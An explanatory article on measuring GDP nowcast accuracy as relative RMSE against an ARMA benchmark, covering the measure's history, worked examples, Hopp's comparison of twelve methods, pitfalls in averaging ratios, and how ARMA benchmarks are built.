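# Relative RMSE against an ARMA benchmark: judging whether high-dimensional nowcasts add information

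## Nowcasts, forecast errors and the reason for a simple comparison

A nowcast is an estimate of an economic quantity for the current or just-ended period, made before the official figure comes out. The most common target is growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. Forecasters usually report a nowcast's accuracy as a relative RMSE, which is its root mean squared error (a measure of how far it typically misses) divided by that of a much simpler forecast. The simple forecast often comes from an autoregressive-moving-average (ARMA) model, which predicts growth only from its own past. A ratio below 1 means that the nowcast was more accurate. Many nowcasts now draw on dozens or hundreds of data series, and economists often cite the ratio as evidence that these series add information beyond GDP's own history.

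### Why GDP needs a nowcast

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes GDP growth for a quarter about a month after the quarter ends, and then revises it. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), released on 29 October, put growth between July and September 2026 at an annual rate of 3.4 percent. Four weeks later, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the figure to 4.3 percent. The final figure takes about three months to appear. Hopp (2022), in *Benchmarking Econometric and Machine Learning Methodologies in Nowcasting*, attributes the delay to the breadth of GDP, which requires statisticians to assemble and adjust a great many sources. Policymakers prefer GDP to quicker but narrower indicators because of that breadth.

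Some of the source data for GDP arrive much sooner than the total. Industrial production, retail sales and foreign trade are published monthly, so an economist can estimate from past data how these series moved with GDP and apply the relation to the current quarter. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta publishes forecasts made this way. Six or seven times a month, its model, described in *GDPNow* (2026), forecasts 13 components of GDP from monthly data and adds them up. On 8 October 2026, three weeks before BEA's first estimate, the model put third-quarter growth at 3.6 percent.

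Meteorologists coined the word "nowcast" in the early 1980s for predictions of the weather in the next few hours. Economists adopted it in the mid-2000s and took up a set of data problems that a textbook regression does not allow for.

GDP is quarterly and most of its timely predictors are monthly, so a model must relate three monthly readings to one quarterly number. Agencies also publish on different schedules. In mid-October a nowcaster may have September's employment figures but only August's trade figures. Economists call the resulting gaps at the end of the data the "ragged edge". The Atlanta Fed fills such gaps with statistical forecasts of the missing months.

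The remaining difficulty is that there are many predictors and few quarters. Quarterly US growth rates begin in 1947, and by the third quarter of 2026 there were only 318 of them. A regression on 100 monthly series, with a separate coefficient for each month of the quarter, would estimate 300 coefficients from those 318 observations. It would fit the past almost perfectly, but mostly by chance. Hopp notes that standard vector autoregressions, which predict several series jointly from their shared past, usually include fewer than ten variables for this reason. A high-dimensional nowcast has many predictors relative to the number of past observations of its target, so it needs some way to constrain its coefficients.

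Four families of model supply such devices:

- A factor model condenses the predictors into one or a few common movements, such as the business cycle, and relates GDP growth to those.
- A penalised regression, such as ridge regression, keeps all the predictors but adds a cost for large coefficients, which shrinks them towards zero.
- A mixed-frequency regression relates quarterly growth directly to monthly values, with a simple weighting curve in place of a free coefficient for every month.
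- A neural network passes the predictors through layers of simple nonlinear functions, whose weights a training algorithm tunes to past data.

Neural networks can have far more weights than there are quarters of GDP data, so developers have to limit overfitting, for instance by stopping training early.

### Measuring the error

A forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast. To summarise many errors, a forecaster squares each one, averages the squares to get the mean squared error (MSE), and takes the square root to return to the original units:

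RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

If a nowcast's errors over four quarters are 2, −2, 1 and 0 percentage points, their squares average 2.25, so the RMSE is 1.5 points. The average absolute error is smaller, at 1.25 points, because squaring gives large errors extra weight. In *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) considered this weighting reasonable for economic forecasts, and most of the nowcasting literature has followed them.

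The errors have to come from periods that were not used to estimate the model, or the model with 300 coefficients would look misleadingly accurate. In an out-of-sample test, the forecaster estimates the model on data up to some date, predicts the next period, records the error, then moves the date forward and repeats the process. Mincer and Zarnowitz did this with their simple extrapolations. They fitted the equations to data from 1947 to 1952 for the 1953 forecast, to data from 1947 to 1953 for the 1954 forecast, and so on up to 1963.

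Their procedure had one leak, which they acknowledged. They chose how many past quarters to include by seeing which choice worked best over the whole of 1953–63, which no forecaster could have known at the time. They judged the effect to be small, though for the level of gross national product (GNP, a close relative of GDP) the RMSE ranged from 15.4 to 18.1 billion dollars depending on the choice. The leak made the extrapolation look more accurate than it should have, so the forecasts under test faced a harder comparison.

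An out-of-sample RMSE of 1.5 percentage points is not enough to judge a nowcast of GDP growth, because almost any sensible guess may have done as well. The Atlanta Fed's nowcast of 8 October, for example, missed BEA's first estimate by 0.2 points. US growth has averaged 3.1 percent since 1947, as James Hamilton reported in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), and a constant forecast of 3.1 percent would have missed by 0.3. Against the second estimate, the nowcast missed by 0.7 points and the constant forecast by 1.2. A single quarter cannot rank two methods, and the nowcast had three weeks of data still to come.

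The difficulty of forecasting also varies over time. Zarnowitz (1992), in *The Record and Improvability of Economic Forecasting*, first published in 1986, averaged the errors of year-ahead forecasts of real GNP growth from 1971 to 1985. The average error was 1.2 percentage points for quarters in business expansions and 3.0 for quarters in contractions. A forecaster whose record covered only expansions would look more than twice as accurate as one who forecast during a recession.

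### From Theil's index to an autoregressive benchmark

In *Forecasting in Its Relation to Government Policy-Making*, the Dutch econometrician Henri Theil (1960) compared the Dutch Central Planning Bureau's forecasts of 23 economic variables with two mechanical rules that take no effort to apply. One was to forecast no change, and the other was to forecast a repeat of last year's change. The Bureau's forecasts were more accurate than both. Theil then proposed a scale for the losses that bad forecasts cause to policymakers, on which a perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of no change scores 1, and there is no upper limit.

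Theil also devised two "inequality coefficients" that apply to the forecast errors themselves. *TheilU*, Signorell's manual page for statistical software, dates them to Theil's books of 1958 and 1966. The 1958 coefficient divides a forecast's RMSE by the sum of the typical size of the actual values and the typical size of the forecasts. It can therefore rank the worse of two forecasts first, as The Economics Network's *Forecast Evaluation using Theil’s Inequality Coefficients* shows with a series that alternates between −1 and 1. One forecast of the series is almost always zero and has an MSE of 0.98. Another is always three times the true value and has an MSE of 4. The 1958 coefficient, for which lower is better, is 0.96 for the first forecast and 0.50 for the second. The 1966 coefficient compares a forecast's errors with those of a no-change forecast, and it ranks the pair correctly, at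 0.50 and 1.00. Relative RMSE has the same form, with a different forecast in the denominator.

The choice of benchmark forecast was already in dispute. John Lehman and James Knowles, who worked for the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote in a comment on Theil's 1960 paper that "no method is inherently naïve". A rule is naive only when someone applies it without regard to the task, and outperforming a badly chosen rule proves little. Their point is persuasive because a no-change forecast is a poor guess for any series that grows year after year.

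Zarnowitz (1967), in *Yardsticks of Predictive Performance*, collected sets of annual forecasts of the US economy from groups of business economists, banks, large corporations and magazines, and labelled each set with a letter. He divided each set's RMSE by the RMSE of each of four extrapolations, which are forecasts that use only the series' own past. For the level of GNP between 1953 and 1963, the RMSE was 16.7 billion dollars for set E and 8.8 billion for set F.

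| Extrapolation of GNP | Its RMSE (billion dollars) | Ratio for set E | Ratio for set F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the last known level | 24.6 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Adds the last known change | 19.3 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Adds the average past change | 15.3 | 1.09 | 0.58 |
| Autoregression on five past quarters | 15.4 | 1.09 | 0.57 |

Set F was more accurate than all four extrapolations. Set E was more accurate than the two cruder rules but less accurate than the other two. Zarnowitz concluded that the crude rules could be used to identify poor forecasts but not to establish that a forecast was good. The autoregression, which predicts a series from a weighted combination of its own past values, came closer to using all the information in those values. But he relied mainly on simpler rules, because the short post-war records made the autoregression's weights hard to estimate.

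Two years later Mincer and Zarnowitz adopted autoregressive extrapolation as their standard. They divided a forecast's MSE by the extrapolation's MSE and called the result the relative mean square error. It is the square of the corresponding RMSE ratio, so set E's 1.09 becomes 1.18. They presented it as generalising Theil's index by allowing any benchmark in the denominator.

Their case for extrapolation began with cost. Ideally, they argued, one would judge a forecast like an investment, by weighing the gain from smaller errors against the expense of producing it. Nobody has those figures in dollars, so they settled for the reduction in error relative to a cheap alternative. Extrapolation is simple and quick, and forecasters nearly always have the recent history of a series. If an expensive forecast is only about as accurate as extrapolation, it is not worth the extra money.

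They also argued that the extrapolation's error measures how hard the series is to predict. In the simplest autoregression, where each value depends only on the one before, the benchmark's error is

benchmark MSE = (1 − ρ²) σ²

where σ² is the variance of the series and ρ is the correlation between one value and the next. A volatile series is hard to extrapolate, and so is one whose past has little bearing on its future. Take two series that both have a standard deviation of 2 points. If ρ is 0 in one of them, its benchmark RMSE is 2, and a forecast with an RMSE of 1.5 has a ratio of 0.75. If ρ is 0.8 in the other, the benchmark RMSE falls to 1.2, and the same 1.5 gives a ratio of 1.25. The forecast is useful in one case and inferior to a cheap rule in the other.

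In Set E, for example, the RMSEs of the GNP and consumer spending forecasts were each about 3.5 percent of the average level of the series. Yet the relative MSE was 1.18 for GNP and 2.86 for consumer spending. Consumer spending rose so steadily in those years that an extrapolation could follow it closely, while the forecasters persistently guessed too low.

Mincer and Zarnowitz argued that forecasters can use past trends and other information as well, so a good forecast should have a ratio below 1 even against the best possible extrapolation. By this argument, an autoregression is not too strict a test. Six of the nine sets of forecasts they examined had a ratio below 1, though each set contained only ten or eleven annual predictions. They also decomposed the ratio, because a forecast can contain useful information and still have a ratio above 1.

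Zarnowitz kept using such ratios for decades. In his 1986 article, he found that the average absolute error in annual forecasts of real GNP growth fell only slightly, from 1.2 points in 1959–67 to 1.0 in 1977–84. The error of a simple benchmark, the mean of the previous four years' growth, rose from 1.7 points to 3.2. The ratio therefore fell from 0.7 to 0.3, and Zarnowitz inferred that forecasting may have improved, because the economy had become harder to predict and the forecasters had kept up. But a four-year average cannot react to a recession until it is over, so part of the fall may reflect a benchmark that suited the calm 1960s better than the turbulent years that followed. For inflation, where the benchmark repeated the previous year's rate, the ratio in 1959–67 was 2.0.

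In *Has Macro-Forecasting Failed?*, Zarnowitz returned to RMSE ratios and to the four kinds of extrapolation he had used in 1967. Every ratio he listed was below 1.

The ARMA model in today's nowcasting papers slightly extends the autoregression of 1969. It predicts a series' next value from the series' recent values and the model's own recent forecast errors, so part of last quarter's surprise can carry over into this quarter's forecast. Of the twelve methods that Hopp compared on US GDP growth, ARMA was the simplest and the only one that used no outside data, which he gives as the reason researchers so often choose it as a benchmark. An AR(p) model uses p past values and no past errors. *Opening the Black Box (2025)*, a study of Singapore's GDP growth, gives each nowcast three relative RMSEs, measured against an AR(3), a random walk (which repeats the last value) and a factor model.

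## How the ratio is computed and read

The calculation is the same whether the benchmark is an AR(3), a random walk or a factor model. Take n past quarters for which both forecasts exist, and call the nowcast's error in each quarter e and the benchmark's error b. Then

relative RMSE = √[(e₁² + … + eₙ²) / n] ÷ √[(b₁² + … + bₙ²) / n]

Both forecasts cover the same quarters, so the number of quarters, n, cancels. The ratio is the nowcast's summed squared errors divided by the benchmark's, all under a square root. If one forecast omitted a few difficult quarters, n would no longer cancel and the ratio would favour that forecast.

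### Eight invented quarters

The growth rates below are invented, in percent, and include one slump.

| Quarter | Actual | Nowcast | Benchmark | Nowcast error | Benchmark error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | −3.0 | −4.5 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
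| 7 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sum of squared errors | | | | 16 | 25 |

The nowcast's RMSE is √(16/8), or 1.41 points, and the benchmark's is √(25/8), or 1.77 points. The relative RMSE is therefore √(16/25), or 0.80.

Most of that result comes from quarter 5. The benchmark missed the slump by 4.5 points, which contributes 20.25, or 81 percent, of its total squared error. The nowcast missed by 3 points, which contributes 9 of its total of 16. Over the other seven quarters, the nowcast was more accurate than the benchmark once, equally accurate twice and less accurate four times, and its relative RMSE was 1.21. If it had missed the slump by 5 points instead of 3, the ratio for all eight quarters would have been 1.13.

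Whether this is a flaw depends on the user. A central bank that mainly wants warning of recessions may accept slightly worse nowcasts in ordinary quarters, and squared errors reflect that preference. Someone who wants to know which forecast will probably be closer next quarter would learn little from the ratio of 0.80.

One could instead divide the errors quarter by quarter and average the results. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) lists several measures of this kind. They can't be computed for the table, because the benchmark's error was zero in quarters 3 and 4. Even a benchmark error of 0.01 would produce a very large quotient. Computing each RMSE first avoids the problem, unless the benchmark is almost perfect throughout. The ratio still depends on the benchmark's quality, since a poor benchmark makes any nowcast's errors look small.

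### Other scales for the same result

Squaring the relative RMSE gives the relative MSE, and subtracting that from 1 gives the proportional cut in mean squared error, also called the out-of-sample R². A relative RMSE of 0.85 gives a relative MSE of 0.7225 and an out-of-sample R² of about 0.28, so the nowcast's mean squared error is 28 percent lower than the benchmark's.

| Relative RMSE | Relative MSE | Change in RMSE | Change in MSE | Out-of-sample R² |
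|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.10 | +5% | +10% | −0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | −5% | −10% | 0.10 |
| 0.85 | 0.72 | −15% | −28% | 0.28 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | −30% | −51% | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | −50% | −75% | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 0.09 | −70% | −91% | 0.91 |

Papers report percentage improvements in either MSE or RMSE. *Forecast combination based forecast reconciliation* (2021) calculates them from MSE ratios, while *Deep Dynamic Factor Models* (Andreini, Izzo and Ricco, 2020) describes its gains in terms of RMSE. For ratios close to 1, the percentage change in MSE is about twice the change in RMSE. A nowcast with an RMSE ratio of 0.85, for example, improves on the benchmark by 15 percent in RMSE and 28 percent in MSE.

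The out-of-sample R² is also easy to misread. It is the share of the benchmark's squared error that the nowcast removes, whereas R² in an ordinary regression is the share of the target's variance that the model explains. Suppose GDP growth has a correlation of 0.4 from one quarter to the next and the benchmark is a first-order autoregression. The benchmark's MSE is then 1 − 0.4², or 84 percent, of the variance of growth. A nowcast with a relative RMSE of 0.85 has an MSE of 0.85² × 0.84, or 61 percent of the variance, so it explains 39 percent. The benchmark alone explains 16 percent, and the nowcast adds the other 23 percentage points.

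Ratios above 1 give a negative R². *Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* (2026) tests predictors drawn from text against a random walk. For GDP growth, the ratios lie between 0.64 and 0.77 at every horizon, so the models' MSE is 41 to 59 percent lower than the random walk's. For inflation four quarters ahead, the ratios run from 0.96 to 1.06, so the models' MSE ranges from 8 percent lower to 12 percent higher.

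### A separate ratio for each date

A nowcaster revises the estimate for a given quarter many times as data arrive, so an estimate made before the quarter begins uses less data than one made after it ends. Careful studies therefore compute a separate ratio for each nowcast date. Andreini and colleagues did this for US GDP between 2006 and May 2020, using 128 monthly indicators. They compared a standard three-factor model with a "deep" version, in which a neural network condenses the indicators into factors. The benchmark was an AR(1).

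| Weeks before GDP release | 30 | 26 | 20 | 14 | 8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep factor model | 0.932 | 0.936 | 0.893 | 0.815 | 0.850 | 0.826 |
| Three-factor model | 1.032 | 1.034 | 0.973 | 0.870 | 0.869 | 0.826 |

The three-factor model was slightly worse than the AR(1) seven months before the release and 17 percent better two weeks before it. Its six ratios average 0.93, which suggests a modest but steady gain rather than this change over time. The average would also make the deep model look better than the three-factor model at every date, although its advantage was largest at the early dates and the two models had the same ratio two weeks before the release.

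The benchmark's error also changes from date to date. Between 14 and 8 weeks before the release, the deep model's ratio rose from 0.815 to 0.850, even though the model had six more weeks of data. This is probably because GDP figures come out about 13 weeks apart, so the AR(1), which uses only past growth rates, received the previous quarter's figure during those six weeks. The ratio can therefore rise while both the nowcast and the benchmark become more accurate, if the benchmark improves faster.

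### Hopp's twelve methods

Hopp (2022) reports every error in his main tables as a share of the ARMA model's error. He tested the methods on three turbulent periods of US economic history: 1972 to 1983, 2005 to 2010, and 2016 to the third quarter of 2021. For each period, he trained the models on data from 1947 up to the quarter before that period began.

The predictors came from 28 monthly and quarterly series, including building permits, exports, retail sales and price indices. Only five go back to 1947. Hopp included a series in a test if it began early enough (by late 1960, late 1991 and late 2005 for the three tests) and filled its missing early values with its average. The later tests therefore used more predictors than the first.

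He made five nowcasts of each quarter, one in each of its three months and one in each of the two months after it. For the second quarter, that means April through August. At each date he deleted the figures that agencies would not yet have published and, for every method except the factor model, replaced them with the series' average. Over the 23 quarters of the last test, each method produced 115 nowcasts.

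Hopp chose the number of lags in the ARMA model with a standard statistical criterion, using only the training data. The software for ARMA and the two vector autoregressions re-estimated their coefficients during the test, while the other nine methods kept the coefficients from the training period. This gave the benchmark an advantage over those nine, but Hopp expected the effect to be minimal because the training periods were decades long.

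Averaged over the five dates, the relative RMSEs were:

| Method | 1972–83 | 2005–10 | 2016–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long short-term memory network (LSTM) | 0.760 | 0.641 | 0.303 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.552 | 0.648 | 0.368 |
| Factor model | 0.708 | 0.862 | 0.507 |
| Mixed-data sampling regression (MIDAS) | 0.771 | 0.794 | 0.533 |
| Ridge regression | 0.836 | 0.775 | 0.545 |
| Basic neural network | 0.979 | 0.803 | 0.484 |
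| Mixed-frequency vector autoregression | 0.836 | 0.904 | 0.556 |
| Ordinary regression | 0.838 | 0.975 | 0.483 |
| Random forest | 0.849 | 0.990 | 0.793 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.859 | 0.999 | 0.779 |
| Decision tree | 0.872 | 1.004 | 0.756 |

The LSTM is a neural network that retains information from earlier months. The Bayesian vector autoregression uses prior assumptions to restrain its coefficients. MIDAS is the mixed-frequency regression with a weighting curve. The last three methods use decision trees, which sort past quarters into groups by their predictor values and forecast the average of the matching group. A random forest averages many trees, and gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

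Every method in a column faces the same benchmark over the same quarters, so the ratios are directly comparable. In 2005–10 the LSTM's MSE was 59 percent lower than the ARMA model's (1 − 0.641²), and the factor model's was 26 percent lower. Ratios across a row are harder to compare because the test quarters and the predictors change between periods. The LSTM's ratio fell from 0.760 to 0.303, but the ARMA model also did exceptionally badly in the pandemic, so the fall doesn't show that LSTMs became better at nowcasting. The gaps between methods may also be partly due to chance, since the last two periods contain only 24 and 23 quarters.

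Averaging the ratio across dates can hide dates when a method was less accurate than the ARMA model. Of the 33 averages, 32 are below 1, but one month before the last month of the quarter, five of the eleven methods were less accurate than ARMA in 2005–10. Ordinary regression had an average ratio of 0.975, but its ratio was 1.196 at that date and 0.574 at the final date.

Ratios at the final date need particular caution because BEA has already published its first estimate of GDP by then, two months after the quarter ends. Hopp included the date because that estimate is subject to revision, but a nowcast is far less useful at that point. In 1972–83 the random forest had ratios between 0.913 and 0.969 at the first four dates and 0.442 at the last, so most of its apparent gain over ARMA came after the official figure would have been available.

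### Squared errors or absolute errors

Hopp also computed a relative mean absolute error (relative MAE), which uses each model's average absolute error instead of its RMSE. For 2005–10, a method was sometimes better than the benchmark on one measure but not on the other.

| Method, 2005–10 | Relative RMSE | Relative MAE |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.641 | 0.727 |
| Ordinary regression | 0.975 | 1.018 |
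| Random forest | 0.990 | 1.035 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.999 | 1.054 |

The random forest's RMSE was 1 percent lower than ARMA's, but its MAE was 3.5 percent higher. All eleven methods had a higher relative MAE than relative RMSE in this period. The same pattern appears in the invented quarters, where the nowcast's absolute errors add up to 10 and the benchmark's to 9, giving a relative MAE of 1.11 and a relative RMSE of 0.80. When the benchmark makes a few very large errors and the nowcast makes smaller ones in those quarters, relative RMSE falls more than relative MAE.

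The difference can run the other way. Han and Tsay (2017), in *High-dimensional Linear Regression for Dependent Observations with Application to Nowcasting*, forecast US GDP growth for 16 quarters from 2013 to 2017 and published the raw errors of their models. Dividing by the ARMA model's errors gives these ratios:

| Method | Median absolute error | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, nine predictors | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
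| MIDAS, employment only | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| MIDAS, seven predictors | 1.29 | 2.05 | 2.30 |

The employment-only model's median error was 22 percent lower than ARMA's, but its RMSE was only 2 percent lower. It must have been more accurate in a typical quarter but lost most of that advantage through large errors in a few quarters. The lasso, a penalised regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, has about the same advantage on MAE and RMSE, so its advantage does not depend on which of the two is used.

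Other forecasting fields have seen the same reversals. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, examined 412 products of a European household-goods maker, whose managers adjusted statistical sales forecasts by hand. The adjustments improved accuracy when measured by the median percentage error but worsened it when measured by a trimmed average of percentage errors.

The best forecast under RMSE can differ from the best forecast under MAE. The mean of the possible outcomes minimises expected squared error, while the median minimises expected absolute error. If there is a 90 percent chance of 2.5 percent growth and a 10 percent chance of a 5 percent fall, the best forecast is 1.75 percent under squared error and 2.5 percent under absolute error. A model that lowers its forecasts to allow for the risk of recession will look better on RMSE than on MAE, as long as recessions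 occur about as often as its forecasts imply.

Neither measure is correct in general, but when a ratio is within a few points of 1, the conclusion may depend on which one the author chose. *Opening the Black Box* reports absolute MSE, RMSE and MAE before its relative RMSEs, so readers can check this.

### Averaging the ratios

Authors average the ratios over dates or horizons to give readers one number per method. Davydenko and Fildes point out that taking the arithmetic mean of such ratios systematically overrates whichever forecast is in the denominator. Suppose a nowcast halves the benchmark's error at one date and doubles it at another. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their mean is 1.25, so the nowcast looks 25 percent worse. If we divide the benchmark's errors by the nowcast's instead, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and the benchmark looks 25 percent worse.

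The geometric mean multiplies the n ratios and takes the nth root, so a halved error and a doubled error cancel out to give √(0.5 × 2) = 1. *fev-bench* (2025), a test suite for forecasting models, combines relative errors this way, and *Cross-temporal forecast reconciliation* (2020) uses the geometric mean to average across forecast horizons.

When RMSE ratios are averaged arithmetically, the choice of benchmark can also change which method ranks first. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) makes this point about computer performance, where engineers also divide results by a baseline, and it applies to nowcasts too. Suppose method A has an RMSE of 3.2 at an early date and 1 at a late date, while method B has an RMSE of 2 at both. One possible benchmark is an autoregression whose RMSE falls from 4 to 2 as new GDP figures arrive. Another is a constant forecast, whose RMSE is 4 at both dates.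 Method A has the lower average ratio against the autoregression (0.65 versus 0.75), but method B has the lower average against the constant forecast (0.5 versus 0.525).

| Way of averaging | A vs autoregression | B vs autoregression | A vs constant | B vs constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of ratios | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean of ratios | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
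| Pooled squared errors | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The arithmetic mean ranks A first when the benchmark is the autoregression and B first when it is the constant, although neither method has changed. The geometric mean ranks A first under both benchmarks.

The last row pools the squared errors of both dates before taking the ratio. This ranking also does not depend on the benchmark, but it puts B first. Pooling gives most weight to the dates with the largest errors, so A's early error of 3.2 outweighs its better result at the late date. The geometric mean gives equal weight to equal percentage changes, so A's halving of the error at the late date more than makes up for its early error.

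*Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024) makes an analogy with shopping, where no shopkeeper would average the discounts on two items to find their total price. With half off a $10 item and 10 percent off a $100 item, the average discount is 30 percent but the bill falls by under 14 percent. Pooling corresponds to adding up the bill, and it measures how much squared error a user would have avoided by following the nowcast at every date. The same work acknowledges that the geometric mean has no such simple interpretation. The geometric mean is also sensitive to ratios close to zero, so *fev-bench* limits every ratio to between 0.01 and 100.

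The choice visibly affects Hopp's results for 2016–21. At the five dates, the LSTM's ratios were 0.737, 0.191, 0.219, 0.202 and 0.220, and the Bayesian vector autoregression's were 0.816, 0.608, 0.153, 0.140 and 0.175.

| Way of averaging, 2016–21 | LSTM | Bayesian vector autoregression |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the five ratios | 0.314 | 0.378 |
| Geometric mean of the five ratios | 0.268 | 0.284 |
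| Hopp's printed average | 0.303 | 0.368 |

Hopp's printed averages match neither mean. They are consistent with averaging each model's RMSE over the dates and then dividing by the ARMA model's average RMSE, which avoids the bias of averaging ratios. Pooling squared errors would require the ARMA model's RMSE at each date, which the tables do not include. If that RMSE had been the same at all five dates, the pooled ratios would be about 0.38 and 0.47.

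The LSTM ranks first on every version, but it was more accurate than the Bayesian model at only the first two dates. The Bayesian model did better at every date from the last month of the quarter onwards. The LSTM's overall lead comes from one date, a month earlier, when its ratio was 0.191 and the Bayesian model's was 0.608. Without that date, the arithmetic mean of the ratios is 0.321 for the Bayesian model and 0.345 for the LSTM. On this evidence, the Bayesian model is the better choice for a forecaster who publishes only one nowcast, at the end of each quarter.

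Averaging relative RMSEs over several horizons can hide how well a model nowcasts. *The Big Macro Nowcasting Ranking*, a web page that compares 85 specifications for US GDP growth over 2003–21, orders them by the mean of five relative RMSEs, from the current quarter to four quarters ahead. Nearly every ratio is close to 1 three or four quarters ahead, but those horizons get the same weight as the current quarter. One version of the lasso has a ratio of 0.774 for the current quarter but 1.102 three quarters ahead, and its average of 0.989 puts it near the bottom. A random walk ranks well above it with an average of 0.947, although its current-quarter ratio is worse, at 0.839.

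Hopp ranked the methods overall by rescaling each period's errors so that the best method scored 0 and the worst scored 1, then averaging the three period scores with a fourth for how much each method's nowcasts changed from month to month. The LSTM came first by a wide margin, partly because its nowcasts were steadier. In 2016–21 its average monthly revision was 0.30 percentage points, against 0.52 for the Bayesian model. But a score on this scale depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Calculated from the published ratios, the ARMA model's score for 2005–10 is 0.80, and it would be 0.92 without the decision tree, which came last in that period.

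## The ARMA benchmark and what happens when it is replaced

Written out, an ARMA model with p past growth rates and q past errors, or ARMA(p,q), is

yₜ = c + φ₁yₜ₋₁ + … + φₚyₜ₋ₚ + εₜ + θ₁εₜ₋₁ + … + θ_qεₜ₋_q

Here yₜ is growth in quarter t, c is a constant and εₜ is the part of growth that the model fails to predict. The φ coefficients weight past growth, and the θ coefficients weight past errors. When p and q are both 0, the model's forecast is the constant.

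### Building the forecast

An ARMA model assumes that the target is stationary, meaning that its average, its volatility and its correlation with its own past stay the same over time. The level of GDP rises from decade to decade, so forecasters model its growth rate, usually calculated as 100 × ln(GDPₜ / GDPₜ₋₁). Inflation-adjusted US GDP was 18,597 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2020 and 18,794 billion in the fourth, which gives growth of 1.05 percent.

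Even growth rates may not be fully stationary. In *GDP nowcasting with artificial neural networks*, Németh and Hadházi (2023) applied two standard tests to US growth from 1960 to 2024. One rejected stationarity and the other rejected non-stationarity.

The forecaster then chooses p and q. Extra terms always improve the fit to past data, so the usual method is an information criterion, which adds a penalty for each coefficient. The two common ones are

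AIC = n ln(σ̂²) + 2k

BIC = n ln(σ̂²) + k ln(n)

where n is the number of quarters, σ̂² is the average squared error in the estimation data and k is the number of coefficients. The forecaster computes the criterion for each candidate model and picks the lowest. With 132 quarters, an extra coefficient has to cut σ̂² by at least 1.5 percent to lower the AIC and by at least 3.6 percent to lower the BIC.

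Some studies skip this step and fix the number of lags. Stock and Watson, in *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models*, tested 18 autoregressive methods on 215 monthly US series. The methods differed in how they chose the lags, whether they included a time trend and how they dealt with possible non-stationarity. Their benchmark was the simplest of these methods, an autoregression with four lags and a constant.

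Estimating an autoregression takes only an ordinary regression of growth on its past values. An ARMA model with q above 0 is harder to estimate because its past errors are unobserved and depend on the coefficients, so software searches for the coefficients and the errors together.

Forecasting is then simple arithmetic. If an ARMA(1,1) has c = 0.5, φ = 0.3 and θ = 0.1, and growth last quarter was 2.0 percent against a forecast of 1.0, the forecast for next quarter is 0.5 + 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 1.2 percent. For the quarter after that, the 1.2 percent forecast replaces the growth rate, which is not yet known, and the unknown error is set to zero, giving 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.86 percent. Further forecasts approach the long-run average of 0.71 percent.

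A benchmark often has to forecast two quarters ahead, because the previous quarter's GDP is still missing when nowcasting starts. Karagiannakis (2025), in *Real-Time GDP Nowcasting in a Data-Rich Mixed-Frequency Environment*, built data sets that were meant to match what a forecaster would have had at the end of each month. In the January and February 2021 data sets, the latest GDP figure is for the third quarter of 2020, so an autoregression must forecast two quarters ahead to reach the first quarter of 2021. But BEA had published its first estimate for the fourth quarter in late January, so the benchmark used older data than forecasters had.

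### Why one series can stand in for a system

Zellner and Palm (1974), in *Time series analysis and simultaneous equation econometric models*, gave a reason for modelling a variable such as GDP from its own past alone, even though it depends on many other series. If a set of variables follows a linear system in which each depends on the past of all the others, it is often possible to solve the system for one variable at a time. The solution is an ARMA equation in that variable's own past, which Zellner and Palm, following the economist Jan Tinbergen, called the "final equation".

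A system of two series shows how this works. Let g be GDP growth and h be growth in building permits, both measured as deviations from their averages:

gₜ = a gₜ₋₁ + b hₜ₋₁ + uₜ

hₜ = r gₜ₋₁ + s hₜ₋₁ + vₜ

To eliminate permits, subtract s times last quarter's growth equation from this quarter's. Permits then appear only as hₜ₋₁ − s hₜ₋₂, which the second equation says is equal to r gₜ₋₂ + vₜ₋₁. Substituting gives

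gₜ = (a + s) gₜ₋₁ + (br − as) gₜ₋₂ + uₜ − s uₜ₋₁ + b vₜ₋₁

The equation contains two past growth rates and no permits. Its combined error is correlated with the previous quarter's error but not with earlier ones, which matches a single past-error term. Growth therefore follows an ARMA(2,1), even though permits help drive it.

Wallis (1977), in *Multiple Time Series Analysis and the Final Form of Econometric Models*, likewise treated the ARMA models of individual variables as one form of the system's solution. In the example, solving for permits instead of growth gives the same two autoregressive coefficients. Wallis developed a test of whether the series in a system have their autoregressive coefficients in common.

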